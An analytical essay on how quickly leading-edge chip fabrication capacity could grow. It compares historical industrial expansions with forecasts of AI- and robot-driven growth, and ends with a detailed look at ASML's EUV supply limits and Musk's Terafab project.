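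Link Magazine's *Investeringen chipfabrieken* reports that SEMI expects 13 new 300 mm fabs or production lines to start up in 2026 and 23 in 2027. Sales will rise faster than capacity, as they have with TSMC. An executive at SEMI expects the chip market to exceed $2 trillion by 2030, according to Focus Taiwan's *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030* (2026). Starting from about $800 billion in 2025, sales would double in less than four years, while wafer capacity growing at 8% a year would take about nine.

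Shipments of blank wafers can mislead in the same way. They rose by 13.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (SEMI, 2026), but part of the rise came from a recovery in demand for ordinary industrial chips, which existing fabs can make.

### Humanoid robots

Before robots can build fabs, they have to be manufactured. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They call this trend anomalous because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

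Other robots give a better idea of what happens as an industry matures. Production of four-legged robots, at about 81,000 a year, doubles every 10 months. Drone production, at 16 million a year, takes 33 months to double. Production of wheeled robots, which are mostly vacuum cleaners, is 33 million a year and doubles every 42 months. Production of robotic arms is 570,000 a year and doubles every 98 months.

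Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In the wartime cases they consider most comparable, a surge in demand multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Annual growth in American fighter production, for example, rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. A similar surge would let drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms double every 10 to 16 months.

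One estimate is that a humanoid plant could open in China in six to nine months. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. In the West, a new plant would take two years or more, but a manufacturer could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else used it.

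Denain and Rivière think that if the surge came at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They assume that people still run the factories and that robots do not speed up the building of more robots. They are optimistic about reducers partly because, unlike chips, reducers need tolerances in micrometres rather than nanometres and can be made without cleanrooms.

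### Drawing on an economy and replicating it

The table compares these cases. The last row is the only one in which a whole economy had to grow.

| Case | Start and end of the period | Doubling time | Where machines and workers came from | What ended or limits the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine tools, 1939–42 | $200 million to about $1.3 billion a year | 1.1 years | Idle plant, new workers, makers of presses and hoists | Arms plants had enough tools |
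| US aircraft, 1939–44 | Under 6,000 to about 96,000 planes a year | 1.25 years | Car factories, about 2 million new workers | Military demand fell |
| Solar panels, 2005–23 | 1.8 to over 600 gigawatts a year | 2.1 years | Chip industry's silicon and toolmakers, then new Chinese suppliers | Too many factories |
| Chips at 7 nm and below, 2024–28 (forecast) | 850,000 to 1.4 million wafers a month | A little over 5 years | Specialised toolmakers, conversion of older lines | Construction time, scarce machines, caution |
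| TSMC, all generations, 2016–24 | About 10 to 17 million wafers a year | About 10 years | The same | The same |
| Humanoid robots, 2022–25 | A few hundred or thousand to about 16,000 a year | 6 months | Existing makers of motors, sensors and gearboxes | Reducers, at about 500,000 robots a year |
| Whole US economy, 1939–44 | Up roughly 90% | More than 5 years | Unemployed people, longer hours | Full employment, then the end of the war |

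A small industry can double quickly because the rest of the economy supplies what it needs. American machine-tool makers accounted for about 0.2% of national output in 1939 and 0.8% in 1942. They could hire four times as many people without other employers running out of workers, and buy more steel without anyone building many more steelworks. If their output had kept doubling every 13 months, it would have exceeded all of 1942's national output before 1950.

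How many times an industry can double quickly depends on how small it starts. If it uses 0.1% of an economy's metal and can obtain at most 10%, it can grow 100-fold, or almost seven doublings, before metal runs short. After that, it can grow only as fast as the metal supply. A whole economy has no larger economy to draw on, so to double, it has to make twice as much of everything it needs, including the power stations and mines that a small industry can use without building them.

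Most of the fast expansions in the table are therefore weak evidence for Binder's growth rate, though they do support the first years of his transition, when machinery and metals double within months. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* compares his model with Epoch AI's robot estimates as a sanity check. The model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year, broadly in line with Denain and Rivière's range. But their estimates depend on drawing parts and factories from a much larger economy, so the match supports his early robot numbers and not his later claim that everything could double about every year.

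The slow growth of whole economies does not refute that claim either. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, among the fastest sustained national expansions on record, yet it doubled only every seven years. China could not manufacture workers, and its people consumed much of what they made. Binder's calculation removes the limit on labor and, at the maximum rate, the loss of output to consumption, and no historical case shows how fast production would grow under those conditions.

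### Where leading-edge chipmaking falls

Chipmaking is small enough to draw on the rest of the economy for a long time as it expands. SEMI forecasts that spending on 300 mm fabs in 2026 will include $149 billion for equipment and $47.5 billion for construction. Together these are less than 1% of the roughly $30 trillion the world invests each year. Quadrupling construction of these fabs would not exhaust the world's steel, cement or builders, although it could strain local supplies.

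Multiplying the 14% growth that SEMI forecasts by Denain and Rivière's wartime factors gives a doubling time of 9 to 18 months for leading-edge chip output. This assumes that chip output could grow as fast as aircraft output did, which is far too optimistic for the first few years. Growth depends on more than an industry's size, and the wartime aircraft industry had car plants to convert, while chipmakers have nothing comparable. Switching phone-chip fabs to AI chips would not increase total leading-edge output, and older fabs would still need new machines.

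The suppliers have a similar problem. A firm that made printing presses in 1940 already had the foundry, machine shop and fitters it needed to make lathes. A camera-lens factory today has some of the skills needed to make EUV mirrors, but its polishing and measuring equipment is not nearly accurate enough. The machine-tool industry more than doubled its workforce in two years, but training a specialist in optics at this level takes 10 years or more.

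Solar manufacturers overcame their shortage of pure silicon in about five years, which is a reason not to treat today's scarcest parts as permanent limits. But several companies already knew how to purify silicon, and new producers could buy much of the equipment. ASML and Zeiss have no rivals that could relieve a shortage in this way.

Leading-edge chipmaking can draw money, buildings and ordinary parts from the wider economy, but its most specialised suppliers have to expand largely from within, by training their own new staff and building much of their own equipment. This limits growth while the industry is still small, many doublings before steel or electricity would. ASML plans to raise EUV output by about 30% a year, which would double it in 2.6 years. That is slower than any of the wartime expansions but about as fast as solar manufacturing grew after 2010.

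## How much AI could speed up fab building

AI could supply some of the skill that chipmaking's most specialised suppliers are short of. Because AI runs on the chips that fabs make, more chips might help build the next fab faster.

### The chip production feedback loop

Davidson and colleagues describe a loop that begins when AI companies use more chips to train and run better AI. The AI directs robots that mine raw materials and build and operate fabs. These fabs make more chips for still better AI, which designs better robots for the next round.

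Two other loops can run without new fabs. In the first, AI can improve AI software, and each round takes about three months, roughly the time needed to train a new leading model. In the second, AI can improve chip designs and the processes for making chips. Each round of this loop takes longer because fabs have to adopt the new technology and then make enough chips to matter. A round of the chip production loop takes longest because it requires building a fab.

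Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the work in the same order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect training data from their own work. Chip research is mostly computer work too, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside chip companies, and researchers have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Chip production involves a huge variety of physical jobs, and robotics has been one of the slower fields of AI. Investors who want quick results will also first fund whatever improves AI within months. AI may therefore be much more capable when it starts building fabs than it was when it first took over software research.

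Their 80% estimate for the production loop is based on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, as long as raw materials last. If the robots also improve the technology even slightly, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The argument works only if machines double along with labour. Suppose output depends on labour L and capital K as follows:

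output = L^0.25 × K^0.75

Doubling both labour and machines doubles output. But ten times as much labour, such as engineers, raises output by only 78% if the fab still has the same lithography machines and other equipment.

The 80% estimate doesn't imply a fast start either. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, all three loops operate together, and AI progress is at first no faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, but later speeds up to a doubling in months or less. Their argument is therefore consistent with little extra chip output for several years. They think chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy available on Earth, which is almost 17 doublings. At 14% a year, that growth would take 88 years.

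### Three kinds of delay

How much AI can speed up building a fab depends on what takes up the time. Some of it goes on thinking and coordination, some on physical labour, and the rest on processes that take just as long whoever runs them.

TSMC's new fabs have an effective lag of about 39 months between ground-breaking and production, allowing for the gradual ramp to full output. Chipmakers don't publish how this time divides up, so all the figures in the table are assumptions.

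| Kind of delay | Examples | Months now | Months with AI doing all office work | Months with AI and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and coordination | Planning, ordering machines, scheduling crews, tracing defects | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical labour | Building the cleanroom, installing and adjusting machines | 17 | 15 | 6 |
| Processes with a fixed pace | Curing concrete, running machines to expose faults, passing wafers through the fab | 12 | 9 | 9 |
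| Total | | 39 | 28 | 19 |

AI could do the planning much faster, and it could start before construction. In many places, permits take additional time on top of the 39 months. AI can write an application in a day, but officials and residents still want time to respond. Xataka reports that hundreds of people have attended local meetings about Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant in Texas. AI also can't settle commercial doubts if buyers don't know how many chips they will want in three years.

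Even without robots, AI can help with physical labour by guiding less experienced workers and making sure that crews have the right parts. Robots could help far more. A crew that works 40 hours a week uses less than a quarter of the available hours, so robots working around the clock at the same pace could finish in about a quarter of the time, if materials kept arriving. The gain would be smaller in Taiwan, where crews often work at night already.

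Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and a wafer takes about two and a half months to pass through a fab. AI can't speed up either process, but it may find ways to avoid waiting. Builders can use steel or precast concrete instead of pouring concrete on site, and simulation might replace some trial runs. If ramping up production requires six full wafer runs in sequence, they take 15 months. A simulation good enough to replace three of them would save seven and a half months.

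Toolmakers face the same three kinds of delay. *Terafab*, by fernandovd, who spent years working on EUV machines at ASML, describes their assembly as mostly manual work by highly trained staff, which robots might eventually do. Mirror polishing is mainly a fixed-pace process. If AI halved the number of correction rounds by predicting the effect of each correction more accurately, every place on the production line could finish twice as many mirrors a year. Saving time at a mirror maker therefore adds capacity, whereas building a fab faster only makes its capacity available sooner.

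### A fab engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States guesses that AI alone would raise the growth rate of fab capacity by 20–30% if it could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Leading-edge capacity would then grow by 16.8–18.2% a year instead of the 14% that SEMI forecasts, and capacity for chips of all kinds would grow by 8.4–9.1% instead of 7%. The engineer bases this guess on more than three years of putting AI to work in fabs and on reading about construction times.

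The estimate covers only the next two to three years. After three years, the world would have 8–11% more leading-edge capacity than it otherwise would. The effect can't be much bigger in that time because most of the fabs that will open by then are already under construction.

AI could raise the output of working chips by more than this. Capacity figures count all wafers, including those with defective chips, and the engineer expects some of the largest gains to be in yield, the share of chips that work. For large AI processors, halving the number of defects can add almost 50% to output without new machines. The engineer doubts that AI could do this by simulation alone, because a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day.

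The engineer thinks adding humanoid robots would change little. Leading-edge fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin an expensive machine. People can also train as technicians fairly quickly, in eight weeks to two years. These are good reasons not to expect much from robots inside fabs, but they apply less well to building sites and the workshops that make EUV machines, where people do much more of the work by hand.

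### Investors' patience and skilled people

Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years, including 12–18 months of waiting for machines. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, counting permits and other preparation. Epoch also finds that each tenfold increase in the computing power an AI company wants adds about a year between planning and use, because larger projects need new data centres, then new power plants as well, and eventually new fabs.

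The delay matters more because investors want to see results before they spend again. If each round of investment expands computing tenfold, computing grows 3.2-fold a year when a round takes two years, but only about 1.6-fold when it takes five. AI companies can grow much faster than fabs for a while by taking chips from other buyers, so these figures are not forecasts of fab capacity.

Epoch AI thinks robots and AI-designed projects could shorten lead times, though it calls this very speculative and doesn't expect the time saved to prevent a slowdown. It cites Colossus, a data centre that xAI completed in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Colossus shows how much time determined builders can save, but most of the equipment in a data centre already works when it arrives, while a fab's owner has to make more than a thousand manufacturing steps work together. Better evidence that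 AI spending pays off could also help, because investors would not have to wait for each project to finish before starting a larger one.

Negele and colleagues found that skilled labor was the limit on making AI chips. This is more useful than their ceiling of 10³⁶ calculations by 2034, because AI might supply some of that labor. If the ceiling counts ordinary calculations, it is too far above current capacity to imply a particular growth rate. A current AI processor performs around 4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so about 8 trillion processors would have to run for a year to reach it.

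AI would probably speed up fab building unevenly. AI tutors could help train technicians almost at once. It would be harder for AI to do the work of the experts who correct EUV mirrors, since few of their skills are written down. An AI system would have to learn by watching them or by experimenting on real mirrors. But once one system had learned, its owner could copy it, so staffing ten new mirror workshops would take hardly more training than staffing one. No toolmaker in the historical expansions had that advantage, and it is the best reason to think that chipmaking could grow faster than those expansions suggest.

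### Why the estimates are so far apart

The Samsung engineer expects growth of about 17% a year, while Damon Binder describes an automated economy that doubles its output every year or two. Much of the gap arises because they are estimating different things.

| Estimate | Period | Robots | Do toolmakers multiply? | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung engineer | Next two to three years | Would add little | No | Leading-edge wafer capacity |
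| Epoch AI | To about 2035 | Too speculative to count on | Not modelled | Computing owned by AI companies |
| Davidson and colleagues | After full automation | Do all physical work | Yes | AI chips |
| Binder | After AI can do all work | Do all physical work | Yes | The whole economy, with chips averaged into electronics |

The lag equation gives a rough idea of how much each difference matters. In it, b is the new capacity an industry starts building each year per unit of existing capacity. For leading-edge chipmaking today, growth of 14% a year and a lag of 39 months imply a b of about 0.2. Binder's economy has a b of about 0.7 when its plants run day and night. The table gives yearly growth rates for b values of 0.2, 0.7 and 2, using the lags assumed above.

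| Lag | b = 0.2 | b = 0.7 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 months (now) | 14% | 32% | 58% |
| 28 months (AI) | 15% | 39% | 74% |
| 19 months (AI and robots) | 17% | 47% | 98% |

Halving the lag without expanding the toolmakers raises growth only from 14% to 17%. Even if fabs took no time to build, growth would be just 22%. A shorter lag would also bring a one-off gain, because plants already under construction would open early, but cutting the lag by 20 months would add at most about 24% to capacity this way. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.7 more than doubles growth without any change in the lag.

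So most of the gap depends on whether the toolmakers and their suppliers multiply. To double every year with a lag of 19 months, the chip supply chain would need to make its own equivalent every six months (a b of about 2). Binder gets close to yearly doubling with a much lower b because most machines and buildings take far less time to produce than a fab. The table somewhat understates how fast chip production could grow because it applies a fab's lag to every workshop in the chain, including those that are faster to build.

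Older chips are made without EUV machines, so their output could grow faster than that of ASML and its mirror supplier. But the loop that Davidson and colleagues describe depends on leading-edge processors, which require those machines.

### Ten years with three kinds of toolmaker

These growth rates apply once an industry is expanding steadily, but the early years look different. Suppose leading-edge capacity starts at 100 units and toolmakers can equip another 14 in the first year. Assume each machine reaches full use two years after the toolmaker finishes it, by which time the building is ready. Machines made before the start add 14 units in each of the first two years, and nothing wears out.

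| End of year | Toolmaking stays fixed | Toolmaking doubles every two years | Toolmaking doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| 2 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 3 | 142 | 142 | 142 |
| 4 | 156 | 162 | 170 |
| 5 | 170 | 190 | 226 |
| 6 | 184 | 229 | 338 |
| 7 | 198 | 285 | 562 |
| 8 | 212 | 365 | 1,010 |
| 9 | 226 | 477 | 1,906 |
| 10 | 240 | 635 | 3,698 |

Chip capacity is the same in all three cases for the first three years, so the Samsung engineer could be right about the next two to three years even if toolmaking were about to start doubling every year. After that, growth with a fixed toolmaking base slows to 6% a year by the tenth year, while capacity in the last column almost doubles every year.

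If AI cut the lag from two years to one, every column would in effect move up a row. With fixed toolmaking, this would add 14 units in the tenth year. With toolmaking that doubles every year, it would add 3,584, nearly as much as the whole industry had. Building fabs faster is therefore worth little until toolmaking compounds.

ASML's planned increases of 30% a year would double its output in 2.6 years, so the middle column is close to what the company already plans up to 2028 without robots. Keeping up the middle column's pace would be harder. By the tenth year, toolmakers would be making about 23 times as much equipment as in the first, or roughly 1,500 EUV machines a year. In the last column, they would be making 512 times as much. At current prices, that would turn the $149 billion that SEMI forecasts for equipment spending in 2026 into $76 trillion, about two and a half times what the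 world now invests each year. Long before then, either the rest of the economy would have to grow too or the machines would have to become much cheaper.

### Terafab as a test

Terafab will show how quickly a well-funded newcomer with an impatient owner can build fabs. Since Musk announced it in March 2026, the plan has grown into a research fab in Austin and a much larger plant in Grimes County, Texas. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) quotes Intel as saying that the project aims to make 1 terawatt of computing a year, meaning chips that together would draw that much power.

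The project also aims to make 1 million wafers a month some time after 2032, 700,000 of them for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. The remaining 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year, would be for processors. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates a terawatt of AI hardware would take about 25 million processor wafers. By that estimate, 3.6 million wafers would support only about 140 gigawatts, which is within the 100–200 gigawatts that, according to Jacobs, Musk wants to produce each year for use on Earth.

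fernandovd calculates that the main processors for a terawatt would need about 256 EUV machines running at full speed, compared with some 330 in use worldwide. He concludes that the target exceeds what the world could offer within a decade by a factor of ten to a hundred.

Terafab is licensing its manufacturing process, 14A, from Intel and has started ordering equipment from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that Musk insists his own companies will build and run the plant, though TSMC might lease part of it.

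*马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工* (史, 2026) reports that Terafab told ASML it might buy 100 machines between 2027 and 2030. If they were all EUV machines and ASML kept raising its output by 30% a year, Terafab would take about a fifth of ASML's output in those years. If each wafer needs 20 EUV passes and each machine prints 110 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, 100 machines could handle about 330,000 wafers a month. That would be enough for the processors but leave almost no capacity for memory. ASML has not included much of this demand in its production forecasts because people at the company think the plan is too ambitious. If ASML doesn't expand production for Terafab, each machine it sends there will leave one fewer for other chipmakers.

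Musk hopes to have a first test chip from Austin in May or June 2027 and volume production at the main plant in the third quarter of 2028, according to Prior (2026), in *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reports that he has also said the third or fourth quarter, with "big error bars". Work on the $16.8 billion first phase began in October 2026, according to construction data cited in Xataka's *Elon Musk acaba de empezar a construir el edificio más grande*, so the schedule allows about two years. New fabs around the world have taken an average of 22 months to start production, and American ones took about 30 months in the 2010s, so the target is not absurd. But Musk's companies have never run a fab, and his target is for volume production, which comes after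 a fab first starts producing chips.

Terafab was already behind schedule in December 2026. Graves (2026) reports in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that it was still filing construction permits for the Grimes County site. According to Prior, a machine due from ASML by the end of the year will not reach Austin until early 2027 because the test line isn't ready for it. Tesla has discussed having Intel make its chips instead if the delays continue. 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元* attributes the late machine to ASML, but 史 agrees with Prior that the building was not ready. The first delay therefore seems to have come from construction, which robots might one day speed up. ASML's limited output will matter more if Terafab tries to buy dozens of machines.

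### Early signs of faster growth

If toolmaking began to compound, toolmakers would have to invest years before the spending affected chip output. In the year-by-year example, toolmakers' output differs between the three cases in the second year, but chip capacity doesn't differ until the fourth. ASML's spending on buildings and equipment fell in 2025. A sustained rise there, and at Zeiss, Trumpf and VDL, would be better evidence of compounding than another increase in TSMC's budget.

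Mirror capacity may be the most informative measure. Outsiders could watch for Zeiss ordering many more polishers, or needing fewer rounds of correction for each mirror. The number of EUV machines ASML ships is easier to follow. The Samsung engineer would reconsider the estimate if AI helped ASML raise shipments from 65 a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans for only about 110 in 2028.

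A much shorter ramp would also be a sign, particularly at a company making a new generation of chips for the first time. If fabs began reaching full output within six months of their first wafers, engineers would probably have learned to replace some trial runs with simulation.

Nothing in chipmakers' fab plans suggests that they are preparing for yearly doubling. Han (2026), in *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*, reports that SEMI counts nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026–2030 and expects plans for another 50 in 2030–2035, or about 18 a year and then 10. The drop doesn't mean that chipmakers expect a slowdown, because companies rarely announce plants so far ahead.

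Sales of AI chips are a poor early sign that AI is speeding up fab building. They can rise steeply for several years because AI companies take wafers from phone makers, even if the number of lithography machines grows no faster than before.
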